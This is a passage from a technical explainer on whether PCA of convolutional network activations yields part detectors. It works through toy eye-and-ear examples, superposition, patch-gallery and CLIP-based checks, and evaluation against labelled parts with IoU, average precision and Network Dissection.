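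### Reading the two ends separately

A component that contrasts two parts can still be used to detect both. In the original example, every position that scores above 1.4 on the first component is an eye, and every position that scores below −1.4 is an ear, so applying the two thresholds separately gives two perfect part detectors.

Looking at several components together helps even more. The pairs of scores for eye, ear and background are (2.83, 2.26), (−2.83, 2.26) and (0, −0.57). The distances between these pairs are the same as those between the original activation vectors, because using all the components only rotates the axes. If we displayed the two scores as two colour channels, each part would have its own uniform colour, even though the second component mixes eye and ear. Similarly, in the coloured pictures by Bakken and colleagues and by Oquab and colleagues, a uniform colour on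 every ear shows that the three components jointly distinguish ears from their surroundings, but each component could still mix parts.

Reading the ends separately works less well once there are more than two parts. Suppose we add a nose with its own channel, also with the value 4, that covers 12% of the positions, while eyes and ears still cover 10% each. The nose then scores 3.40 on the first component, at the high end, while eyes and ears both score −1.44, at the low end. Because eyes and ears have the same score, no threshold on this component can separate them. The second component, eye minus ear, does separate them, so a viewer would have to use both components to distinguish all three parts.

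Parts can also cancel each other out. A position containing both an eye and an ear, with activation vector (4, 4), scores 0 on the eye-minus-ear component, the same as the background. Such positions are likely in real layers because receptive fields are wide enough to cover neighbouring parts. They can also change the order of the components. If 2% of all positions contain both parts and each part still appears at 10% of positions, the covariance rises from −0.16 to 0.16, and the eye-plus-ear component becomes the first.

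In other cases, one end of a component mainly reflects the absence of a part. When eyes covered 5% of the positions and ears 15%, eyes had the lowest score on the first component, but the background scored only 0.37 higher and covered sixteen times as many positions. A little noise would mix eyes and background at the low end. A viewer who expected a contrast might call this component "ear versus eye", but it separates ears from everything else.

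### Whole faces and parts of faces

Long before convolutional networks became popular, researchers had noticed that principal components need not be parts. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) built on earlier work by Sirovich and Kirby and applied PCA to photographs of faces. They treated each photograph as a vector of pixel brightnesses, subtracted the average face, and computed the principal components. Each component was a picture of a ghostly face, which they called an eigenface.

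Turk and Pentland used seven eigenfaces, computed from 16 photographs, in many of their tests. To recognise someone, the system computed the person's score on each eigenface and compared the scores with those of known people. Turk and Pentland warned that eigenfaces do not necessarily correspond to features such as eyes, ears and noses. An eigenface shows variation, departing from uniform grey wherever the training faces differ. This did not hinder recognition, which only requires that different people have different scores.

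Lee and Seung (2001) attribute this kind of result to PCA's weak constraint, orthogonality, which allows many components to contribute to every image and partly cancel one another. They had previously used PCA and other decompositions to compute 49 basis images each from 2,429 face images of 19 × 19 pixels. Many of the PCA basis images had no obvious visual meaning, and some looked like distorted whole faces. NMF, which can only add basis images together, gave localised images of mouths, noses and other parts of the face.

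The same cancellation occurs in the eye-and-ear example. To rebuild the eye vector (4, 0), we start from the mean (0.4, 0.4), then add (2, −2) from the first component and (1.6, 1.6) from the second. The second component adds 1.6 units of ear to the description of an eye, and the −2 from the first cancels them along with the 0.4 from the mean. If we keep only the first component, the reconstruction is (2.4, −1.6), but no channel can be negative after the ReLU. Fel and colleagues make the same criticism of PCA in general. NMF with two directions would recover the eye and the ear in this example.

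The comparison with faces has limits. In the face experiments, a component is a set of pixel weights, so it can represent a part only if most of those weights are close to zero. In a convolutional layer, a component is a set of channel weights applied at every position, so its score map can be confined to the ears even if all 512 weights are large. The face results therefore show how orthogonality and cancellation can produce components without an obvious meaning, but they do not show that score maps from a convolutional layer will cover whole objects. Lee and Seung also did not expect NMF to find parts in every set of images, for example when the viewpoint varies greatly.

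### More concepts than channels

The examples so far have had at least as many channels as parts. A real layer may encode more concepts than it has channels, which is called superposition. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels and feeds a classifier with 1,000 classes, many of which have several distinctive parts. This makes superposition plausible but does not prove it, because classes can share parts and the classifier also uses the parts' positions.

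*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the directions of represented features can all be orthogonal only if there are no more features than dimensions. Beyond that number, some directions must overlap. A layer with many channels can still hold a very large number of almost orthogonal directions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept that is present also produces a slight response along the directions for other concepts. The network can tolerate this interference if most concepts are absent most of the time.

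Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

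PCA can return only two components for the pentagon's five features. If the features are equally strong and equally frequent, the variance is the same in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Even an axis that points exactly at one feature, giving it a score of 1, gives two others 0.31 and the remaining two −0.81, so its low end mixes those last two.

The opposite pairs suit PCA better, because the network stores one feature at each end of an axis, but they occurred in a layer without a ReLU. After a ReLU no value is negative, so two activation vectors can never be more than 90° apart. Any contrast PCA finds in such activations arises only after centring, which subtracts the average from each vector.

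*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) provides some evidence of superposition in convolutional image networks. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation vector from a few directions in a learned set, which can contain more directions than the layer has channels. Gorton found interpretable features that were not visible in individual channels, and split some mixed channels into cleaner features.

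O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, examined the same 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3 as Graziani and colleagues. One channel responded strongly to both apples and sports scenes, and most of the channels they analysed were mixed to some degree. They suggest this may be because the layer has a very large number of features to represent. They also argue that directions built from mixed channels are likely to be mixed too. This is not inevitable, since their own method separates apples from sports with two different combinations of channels. In the eye-and-ear example, by contrast, PCA mixes channels that were clean.

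The amount of superposition in a given layer is harder to establish. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. They measure how evenly the total activation is spread over the learned directions, convert this into an effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons. For convolutional layers, they treat positions as samples and channels as dimensions, as PCA does here.

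In networks trained to sort or reverse short sequences, the researchers found that the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons, so superposition is not universal. The absolute numbers also depend on the autoencoder's size, and the researchers recommend using them mainly for comparisons. They note that a network could have 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones if most were rarely active. A low effective number would therefore not show that a layer has fewer concepts than channels.

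The limit of 512 components is unlikely to matter for small batches, where parts are easiest to see. A photograph of one dog contains perhaps a dozen nameable parts, and most visualizations show only three components, which have six ends in total. Superposition matters here mainly because it forces directions to overlap, and overlapping directions cannot all be principal components.

### When PCA does recover parts

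The conditions under which PCA succeeds follow from a simple model. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of part directions $d_i$, each of length one, multiplied by strengths $a_i$ that vary from position to position:

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

If the directions are orthogonal and the strengths are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix satisfies

$$C d_i = \mathrm{Var}(a_i)\, d_i$$

Each part direction is then an eigenvector, and the variance along it is the variance of the part's strength. If these variances are all different, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign, and PCA returns exactly one part per component. A part appears among the first few components only if its variance is larger than that of most other sources of variation in the batch.

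The original example satisfies only the first condition. The eye and ear directions are orthogonal, but their strengths have equal variances and a correlation of −0.11. When the variances are equal, even a tiny correlation rotates the components by the full 45°. If the correlation were zero, every pair of perpendicular axes would fit equally well. *SAR Tomography via Nonlinear Blind Scatterer Separation* (2020) illustrates this with simulated signals of equal variance, which PCA recovers only up to an arbitrary rotation. With unequal shares of 5% and 15%, the correlation is only slightly weaker, at −0.10. But one channel has almost three times the variance of the other, so the components lie within about 5° of the parts.

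Real layers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. After a ReLU, two part directions are orthogonal only if they share no channels. The strengths of parts are correlated because parts either exclude one another at a position or fall within the same receptive field. Pairs of parts with similar variances must also be common, and a small change in the images can noticeably alter the components for such pairs. PCA is most likely to isolate a part that is large or strongly activated compared with the others in the batch and that shares few channels with them.

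The same problem arises wherever people interpret principal components as real causes. *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis* (Hope, Price and colleagues, 2024) studies how likely components are to capture the true sources of variance in a data set, with an application to cognition after stroke. For a convolutional layer, the list of variances shows whether two components have nearly equal variances. It doesn't show whether the part directions are orthogonal or their strengths uncorrelated, because the components are orthogonal and their scores uncorrelated whatever the parts are like.

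## Checking a component without part labels

Checking whether a component separates parts cleanly requires examining the image regions that score high or low on it, because PCA's output alone cannot settle the question. A person can do this by eye with only a network and a folder of photographs. A second network can then repeat the check on many more components than a person has time to inspect.

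### Inspecting the patches

The first step is to split the photographs into two sets, run PCA on the first, and use the stored $\mu$ and $V$ to compute score maps for the second. The second set is needed because components fitted to a few images partly describe those particular images. If one dog in a batch of six wears a red collar, the collar can pull a component towards itself and then fill the top scores, making the component look like a collar detector. In new photographs without the collar, the top patches show what else the direction responds to. The second set should be at least as varied as the images on which the component will be used. For example, a component fitted to dogs may look like a clean eye detector in dog photographs but also respond to coat buttons in photographs of people.

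Each end of the component needs its own gallery of patches and its own name. If eyes have large positive scores and ears have large negative ones, sorting by absolute score would put both in one gallery, and the component would appear to mix the two parts when it separates them. Looking only at the high end would miss the ears. An end may also show only assorted background, in which case it should be labeled as matching no particular part.

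The galleries should cover the whole range of scores. Suppose eyes score about 3 on a component and nostrils about 2, each varying by a few tenths. The sixteen highest-scoring patches will almost certainly all be eyes, but a detector with a threshold of 1.5 will return both eyes and nostrils. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, acknowledge that their method can miss concepts at moderate activations because it uses only a neuron's 50 strongest patches. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a simple similarity model to predict which of two images activated a direction more strongly, given examples of strongly activating images. The model's accuracy fell as the images came from less extreme parts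 of the range.

One way to cover the range of a component's scores is to divide it into ten bands of equal width and draw a few patches at random from each. Bands with equal numbers of positions would cover the extremes less well, because most positions usually score near the middle. Taking at most one patch per photograph in each band prevents a single large ear from supplying all of that band's patches.

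It is better to show viewers the image patch that a position responds to than the whole photograph, because given a whole dog they can name whichever part they expect to find. Gupta and Kumar describe cropping to the receptive field, but this does not always help. In the last two blocks of ResNet-50, which they study, the formula of Araujo and colleagues gives receptive fields of 267 and 427 pixels, both wider than the 224-pixel image. A smaller crop around the centre of the field is more informative, and its size can be tested by greying out everything outside it and running the network again. If the score at that position barely changes, the crop contains most of what the component responds to, although the artificial edge can also disturb the score.

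Finally, a second person should name the galleries without seeing the first person's names. Someone who has just read "ear" will tend to see ears and excuse the patches that don't fit. It also helps to shuffle the galleries and add a few made from random positions. If the second person confidently names those too, their other names are weak evidence. This check can catch careless labels, but it doesn't replace a controlled study.

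### Why a high average is not enough

Automatic checks replace the viewer with a second model, often CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. The model turns each top-scoring patch into a vector called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Klindt and colleagues scored each direction by the average pairwise similarity of its top five images, using features from another image network rather than CLIP. They compared single channels, principal components, NMF directions and k-means directions in an early layer of a ResNet50, and the k-means directions scored highest. They also tested whether the similarity model made the same choices as people. Agreement was modest, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 in early layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was weaker in later layers,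 where whole parts are more likely to appear.

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) score the purity of directions that sparse autoencoders find in CLIP's vision transformer. For each direction, they take the 16 images with the highest activation averaged over all patches, convert the images' labels into CLIP text embeddings, and average the cosine similarities between those embeddings. They count a direction as pure if the average exceeds 0.75.

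This score compares labels of whole images, so it is weak evidence about parts. A direction that responds to both the eyes and the noses of beagles could get sixteen "beagle" labels and a perfect 1, while a clean eye detector that works on dogs, owls and people would score lower. Embedding the patches themselves solves this problem but requires a new threshold, because CLIP's image and text embeddings follow different distributions (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026, *SCoCCA*).

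A more basic problem would remain even with a well-chosen threshold. Suppose eight of the sixteen embeddings belong to eyes and eight to wheels, with a similarity of 0.90 within each group and 0.65 between them. Of the 120 pairs, 56 lie within a group and 64 between groups, so the average is

$$\frac{56 \times 0.90 + 64 \times 0.65}{120} \approx 0.77$$

The component passes as pure even though it contains two concepts. A rarer second concept is even harder to detect. With fourteen eyes and two wheels, the average similarity rises to 0.84, and the component would fail only if the similarity between eyes and wheels were below 0.26.

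### Looking for groups

The silhouette coefficient measures group structure directly. For each patch, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other group. The coefficient is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all patches. Taking distance as one minus cosine similarity, the eight eyes and eight wheels have $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.35$, so $s = 0.71$. If all sixteen patches were instead equally similar to one another, at 0.77, every possible split would have $a = b$ and a silhouette of zero. The two cases have the same average similarity but very different structure, so a check on a component has to examine both.

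Real components show a similar discrepancy. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding cleaner directions in DINOv2 and reports several measures for DINOv2's original units and for principal components.

| Measure | Original units | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the 30 top examples, using CLIP (higher is better) | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| Separation when those examples are split into two groups (lower is better) | 23.45 | 23.45 |
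| Average similarity of the 100 top images, using DINOv2's own vectors (higher is better) | 36.2 | 33.0 |
| Comparisons won when three vision-language models judged coherence | 42.8% | 53.9% |

PCA raised the average similarity in CLIP without bringing the two groups any closer together. With DINOv2's own vectors, it lowered the average. The second row does not support the conclusion that PCA produced cleaner directions, though the first row alone would suggest it. These measures use the most activating examples, so as described they cover only one end of each component.

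The separation measure always divides the examples in two, so even a single concept gets a value above zero. Gupta and Kumar's polysemanticity index has the same limitation. For each channel of ResNet-50, they embed the top 50 patches with CLIP, run k-means with two to five groups, never one, and keep the number with the best silhouette. They then combine the silhouette with measures of how well the groups match the images' class labels and how much better the best text description of each group fits than the second best.

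In one channel, 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage. Another channel responded to dog faces throughout and had a lower index. These examples are plausible, but the rankings were unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original.

### Choosing a null baseline

A silhouette of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a null baseline, which is the value the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Gupta and Kumar compute a baseline for each of the three measures in their index, convert each measure's difference from its baseline into a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the three values. The index separated real channels from the baseline with an area under the curve of 0.987 in the last block and 0.940 in the block before it.

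However, their baseline for the silhouette cannot work as described. They rotate all the embeddings at random, which leaves every distance unchanged, so k-means should find the same groups with the same silhouette, apart from differences due to its random starting points. They report an almost perfect separation for this part of the index, so either the code differs from the description or the result has another cause.

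The baseline depends on the question. To test whether the patches are unusually alike, one can compare their average similarity with that of the same number of patches from random positions in the same photographs. In a set of dog pictures, this baseline may already be high. To test whether the patches form several groups, one can compare them with artificial points drawn from a single smooth distribution with the same mean and spread as the embeddings, clustered in the same way. K-means will split these points into clusters too, so the component should be called mixed only if the real patches have a clearly higher silhouette score.

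Another baseline tests PCA's choice of axes by randomly rotating the first ten components within the space they span and collecting the top patches for each rotated axis. Together, the rotated axes capture the same variance as the original components, so if their patches look just as coherent, PCA's axes have no advantage. Outscoring single channels is weaker evidence of learned concepts, because Klindt and colleagues found that k-means directions did so even in untrained networks.

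Whichever baseline is used, more tests produce more false positives. Testing both ends of twenty components takes forty tests, so about two would pass a 5% cut-off by chance.

### Adapting the neuron tests to components

Gupta and Kumar's index needs a few changes before it can test a component. The component's score replaces the channel's activation, and the procedure runs separately on each end of the component. The class-label term must be removed, because the labels may not exist and the term could penalise a clean eye detector for grouping its patches by species. The silhouette needs a working baseline and a way to return a single group.

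DUNE groups the examples by their causes inside the network instead of their appearance. An input with value $q_i$ and weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i q_i$ to a neuron. For each of the neuron's strongest activations, Bağcı and colleagues collect these contributions into a vector and scale it to unit length. They then cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and does not need their number in advance. In their examples, it found between one and eight groups per neuron. They also split the neuron into one subunit per group, but checking a component doesn't require that step.

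They did not apply this grouping to principal components, but the extension is simple. A component combines many channels, and after the ReLU only channels with positive activations affect the sum. With $W_{ji}$ the weight from input $i$ to channel $j$, and $b_j$ the channel's bias, a fixed number it adds to its weighted sum, the uncentred score at one position is

$$v \cdot x = \sum_{j:\,x_j>0} v_j\Big(b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}q_i\Big)$$

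The contribution of input $i$ is therefore $q_i \sum_{j:\,x_j>0} v_j W_{ji}$. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each 3 × 3 filter covers 512 channels, so every position has 4,608 contributions. Centring shifts all scores by the same amount and doesn't affect the contributions. For the low end of the component, $v$ changes sign.

Some low-scoring positions may have no contributions. In the earlier example with equal shares of eyes and ears, the background has the lowest score on the eye-plus-ear component only because both channels are zero there. Such positions belong in a separate inactive group, since a list of zeros has no direction to cluster.

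This method doesn't rely on a second model to measure similarity, but it assumes that different concepts activate a neuron through different inputs. Even if that is true, a single concept might also activate the neuron through different inputs. For example, upright and floppy ears are the same part but might activate it through different channels.

### The second model's biases

A second model can only group patches by differences that its embeddings represent. CLIP learned from captions, which probably mention animals more often than their parts. It might therefore place a dog's ear close to the dog's nose and far from a cat's ear. A component that mixes dog ears and noses would then look clean, while one that picks out ears on both dogs and cats would look mixed. Enlarged crops also differ from most of the pictures CLIP learned from. When Gupta and Kumar switched to another CLIP text encoder,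 the new scores for how distinctly the groups could be named had a rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the original ones.

Comparing the patches using the embeddings of the network under study avoids some of these problems but makes the test circular. If the network represents eyes and buttons almost identically, its embeddings will not reveal that a component responds to both. A quick control is to crop a dozen ears and a dozen noses by hand and check whether the second model separates them. If it doesn't, finding one group among a component's patches is little evidence that the component responds to only one part.

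### One concept or two

Even a perfect second model would not settle how finely to divide concepts. A component that responds to left and right eyes represents one concept if the label is "eye", but two if the labels are "left eye" and "right eye". Similarly, "small dark circle" describes both eyes and dark buttons. Bağcı and colleagues instructed their vision-language judges to accept a shared colour, texture or shape as a single concept, so a gallery of eyes and buttons could count as coherent. Someone who wants an eye detector would still consider that component mixed, because it marks buttons on coats as well as eyes.

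The level of detail should therefore depend on the intended use and be fixed before anyone looks at the patches. Clustering settings also affect the level of detail, since a smaller minimum group size can split "eye" into several kinds of eye.

Researchers can test some disputes about what a component detects. If the embeddings form separate groups for left and right eyes, they can mirror the patches in one group and embed them again. If the groups then merge, they differed mainly in orientation. If a component scores both eyes and buttons highly, researchers can add photographs of other small dark circles, such as olives, nostrils and distant wheels. If these also score high, "small dark circle" is a fair name for what the component detects. If only eyes and buttons do, that name is too broad and "mixed" is a better description.

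## Measuring components against labelled parts

In some image datasets, people have outlined the eyes, ears and legs in every photograph or marked their centres. Here these annotations are used only to check the results of PCA, for example by measuring how much of what a component marks is an eye and how many of the eyes it finds. The labels also define in advance what counts as one part, which embeddings from a second model do not.

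Annotations label individual pixels, but a score map has one value per grid position, so the two have to be brought to the same resolution. We can give each grid position the label of the pixel at its centre, or enlarge the score map and compare it with the annotation pixel by pixel. Enlarging penalises small parts. In a 14 × 14 grid over a 224-pixel image, each position stands for a square of 256 pixels. A 12 × 12 pixel eye has an area of 144 pixels, so even if the map marks exactly the right square, the eye fills 56% of the marked area. On the 7 × 7 grid at the end of many networks, it fills 14%.

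### Which labels are available

PASCAL-Part adds part outlines to PASCAL VOC, the source of Bakken and colleagues' photographs. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used its outlines of 107 parts in six kinds of animal. Cats have separate outlines for their eyes, ears, nose, neck, paws and tail, so the dataset is suitable for testing the claims about ears and noses. However, many of the animals are small or partly hidden, and their eyes may then be far smaller than one grid position.

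PartImageNet labels parts in ImageNet photographs, so its images resemble VGG16's training images and may include some of them. The dataset's labels are coarse. For four-legged animals, they cover the head, body, feet and tail, but not the eyes or ears.

CelebAMask-HQ has 30,000 portraits with outlines of the eyes, eyebrows, ears, nose, lips and hair. The labels are detailed but cover only human faces, which are not a class in ImageNet. The portraits are also aligned, so the eyes are in nearly the same place in every image, and a component that responds only to that place would look like an eye detector. Scoring each component's map against another person's outlines shows how much of the overlap comes from the alignment.

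The bird dataset CUB-200-2011 marks the centres of 15 body parts in 11,800 photographs of 200 species. Because overlap is undefined for a point, Wang and colleagues counted detections close to a marked point. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from the peak of a channel's map to a landmark, such as the bird's head, and calculated how much this distance varied between photographs. It should vary little if the channel always peaks on the same part.

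For ordinary VGG16 channels, the standard deviation was 0.137 of the image diagonal, or about 43 pixels in a 224-pixel image. It was 0.076 in a version of VGG16 that Zhang and colleagues trained to tie each filter to one part. This measure uses only the highest peak, so a second, slightly weaker peak on the tail would not worsen a channel's score.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose we have 200,000 labelled positions from about 1,020 photographs, each divided into a 14 × 14 grid. We set a threshold so that the top 0.5% of a component's scores, or 1,000 positions, exceed it. Of these, 620 are on eyes, 250 on noses and 130 on background. The whole set has 1,550 eye positions and 1,000 nose positions.

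If $M$ is the set of marked positions and $S$ the set of positions labelled with a part, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. For eyes, the intersection is 620 and the union is 1,000 + 1,550 − 620 = 1,930.

| | Eye | Nose |
|---|---|---|
| Marked positions on the part | 620 | 250 |
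| Positions on the part in the whole set | 1,550 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Precision falls when the component marks things other than eyes, and recall falls when it misses eyes. IoU falls in both cases, so we cannot tell from a low IoU alone which error occurred. A component that marks nothing but eyes and finds only a third of them has an IoU of 0.33, almost the same as the mixed component above.

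Each end of a component needs its own calculation and its own gallery of patches. For the low end, we mark the 0.5% of positions with the lowest scores and compare them with every part again.

Average precision avoids the choice of threshold. We sort all positions by score and go down the list, noting the precision each time we reach a position on the part. If the part has $K$ positions and the $k$-th of them appears at rank $r_k$, then

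$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

With three eye positions at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87. To score the low end, we sort in the opposite order. A random order gives an average precision of roughly the part's share of all positions, which is 0.008 for eyes in the larger example.

Average precision can also reveal a second part to which a component gives moderate scores. Suppose a component ranks all 1,550 eye positions first and all 1,000 nose positions next. Its average precision is 1 for eyes and 0.23 for noses, while a random ranking would give 0.005 for noses. The 1,000 highest-scoring positions would show only eyes.

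### One component, two part labels

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses IoU to name the single channels of a network. It relies on Broden, a dataset of about 63,000 images with 1,197 labelled concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, write out the procedure. It takes a channel's values at all positions of all images and finds the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of its image and marks the pixels above that value. With $M(x)$ for the marked pixels of image $x$ and $S_c(x)$ for those labelled with concept $c$, it computes

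$$\text{IoU}(c) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so pixels that the channel marks in photographs without the concept also lower its score. The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU. According to Zhang and colleagues, Network Dissection requires an IoU above 0.04. The same procedure works for a component if we replace the channel's values with the component's scores and repeat the procedure for each end of the component.

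In the example, eyes and noses both easily pass the 0.04 cut-off, so one end of the component qualifies as a detector of two parts. The component would pass as an eye detector with only 99 of the 1,000 marked positions on eyes. Choosing positions at random would put about eight on eyes, so the cut-off is well above chance, but it is a very weak requirement for a clean component.

Zhang and colleagues also consider 0.04 too lenient for parts. They require 0.2, apply it to each image separately, and report the share of images in which a filter meets it for its best part. In our example, a cut-off of 0.2 would accept eyes at 0.32 and reject noses at 0.14. The component would then count only as an eye detector, even though it also responds to noses.

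We can't detect the mixture from the best label's scores either. If the 250 nose positions were scattered over background instead, the precision, recall and IoU for eyes would stay the same, so we have to look at the other parts as well.

The simplest additional figure is the margin between the best and second-best part. Here it is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, but it would be almost 0.32 if the noses were background. The margin is only informative when the parts are labelled at the same level of detail. A good eye component would have a tiny margin if the dataset labelled left and right eyes separately, and a misleading one if it labelled both "eye" and "head".

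A second figure measures how widely the marked positions are spread over the parts. Let $q_k$ be part $k$'s share of the marked positions that lie on any part, and compute

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big)$$

This measure is 1 when all these positions are on one part and 2 when they are divided equally between two. The shares for eyes and noses are 0.71 and 0.29, which gives 1.82. But eyes are more common in this set. Calculating the shares from the recalls of 0.40 and 0.25 instead gives 1.95, so the component responds to the two parts almost equally relative to how common they are. Neither version counts the 130 background positions, so precision is still needed.

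These figures also depend on the threshold. La Rosa and colleagues found that lowering it changed the labels given to single channels and favoured some categories of concept over others. They recommend reporting several scores together, including two that amount to precision and recall. For a component, it makes sense to repeat the calculation at a few thresholds and check whether the second part appears only at the lower ones.

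### Scores for a whole basis

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) extended Network Dissection from single directions to a whole basis. They chose each direction's label on one set of images and measured its IoU with that label on another. They then calculated two scores, $S^1$ and $S^2$, from these IoU values.

The scores $S^1$ and $S^2$ are each the area under a curve, drawn as an IoU cut-off goes from 0 to 1. For $S^1$, the curve gives the number of directions whose IoU reaches the cut-off. For $S^2$, it gives the number of different labels among those directions. So $S^1$ is the sum of all the IoU values, and $S^2$ is the sum after keeping only the best direction for each label. If two directions are eye detectors with IoUs of 0.32 and 0.20, and a third is a wheel detector with 0.10, then $S^1$ is 0.62 and $S^2$ is 0.42.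 Neither score uses a direction's second-best label, so they don't measure how much a direction mixes parts.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared single channels with directions from their own method, which rotates the axes until each position exceeds the threshold on only a few of them. They also tested 660 directions from classifiers trained on the object and part labels. On the last layers of ResNet18 and VGG16, their unsupervised directions had a higher $S^1$ than the trained directions but a lower $S^2$. On VGG16, even single channels had a higher $S^1$ than the trained directions. The trained directions included only one per concept, while the other bases could raise their $S^1$ with many detectors of the same concept. $S^2$ therefore better indicates how many concepts a basis covers.

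This study did not include PCA, but Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) did in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They compared principal components with single channels, NMF and directions from a newer version of the method, which no longer requires the directions to be orthogonal. They used the last convolutional layer of each of five networks. The table gives results for bases with as many directions as the layer has channels. Average precision is the mean over all directions, each tested on the label Network Dissection gave it.

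| Network | AP, components | AP, channels | AP, learned | $S^2$, components | $S^2$, channels | $S^2$, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 37.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Inception V3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| ResNet50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 3.6 | 16.6 | 33.0 |

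Principal components came last on both measures in every network. NMF scored close to single channels, with an average precision of 0.43 on ResNet18 and 0.31 on VGG16 when it used 448 directions. Classifiers trained on the labels reached an average precision of 0.77 on ResNet18, but their mean IoU was only 0.20. A low IoU may therefore be close to the best a linear detector can achieve on such a layer.

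Components did better on $S^1$ in one case, EfficientNet, where they scored 48.0, compared with 35.9 for channels and 40.4 for the learned directions. Their $S^2$ was only 3.1, so most of that $S^1$ score came from components that repeated one another's labels.

### How much this says about parts

The results cover all kinds of concepts, few of them parts. Of the 512 components of ResNet18, 180 passed the cut-off of 0.04. Of these, 125 detected textures and only five detected parts, covering two different part names. Single channels gave 11 part detectors covering eight names. The first 384 components already included five part detectors covering two names, so adding the components with the least variance did not help.

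The other networks had more components with part labels but hardly more variety in those labels. In EfficientNet, 80 components shared four part names, while 28 channels covered 11. In Inception V3, 58 components shared two names, while 13 channels covered five. These counts don't show whether components with the same name respond to different views of one part or are mixed components that each overlap slightly with a common part.

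The thresholds also differed. Doumanoglou and colleagues used the top 0.5% of values for channels and NMF, but report using the top 20% of scores for PCA. In our set of 200,000 positions, a 20% threshold marks 40,000 of them. Even if these included all 1,550 eye positions, the component's IoU would be 1,550/40,000, or 0.039, just below the cut-off.

Judging by the paper's results, the threshold was probably closer to 2%. On ResNet18, the average position exceeded the threshold on 10.05 of the 512 components, or 2.0%, whereas a 20% threshold would give about 102. Mean recall was only 0.14, but marking 20% of positions at random would give 0.20. In our example, the best possible precision for eyes is 0.39 with a 2% threshold and 1 with the 0.5% threshold. The reported precisions on ResNet18, 0.25 for components and 0.69 for channels, therefore can't be compared fairly.

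A looser threshold can also raise IoU. A concept that covers 10% of the positions can have an IoU of at most 0.05 when a direction marks 0.5% of them, but up to 0.20 when it marks 2%. This favours large concepts and may explain some of the lead in $S^1$ on EfficientNet. Average precision is less affected because it uses the whole ranking, although the threshold still influences which label each direction is tested on. Average precision is therefore the stronger evidence that the average component matches its label less well than the average channel does.

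The test put PCA at a disadvantage in two other ways. It scored only the high end of each component, but the sign is arbitrary, so the low end could have matched a part just as well. It also used Broden, which contains scenes, objects and textures of every kind, whereas parts tend to appear in the leading components when the images are narrowly chosen. The results are a good reason to doubt that PCA on a broad collection of images produces many part detectors. They provide little evidence about PCA on a batch of dog images with the background removed, and they don't include separate scores for eyes, ears or noses.

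Doumanoglou and colleagues also ran their method with all directions required to be orthogonal. With 448 directions on ResNet18, average precision was 0.47, compared with 0.52 without the requirement and 0.16 for PCA. Orthogonality alone therefore cannot explain PCA's low score. The rule for choosing the axes probably matters more, as it did in the eye-and-ear example.

Some concepts, however, lie too close together to fit any orthogonal basis. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' 2023 study, the angles between the 660 trained directions for ResNet18 averaged 85.7°, but the smallest was 45.5°. The high average is expected, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

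### Controls for a fairer test

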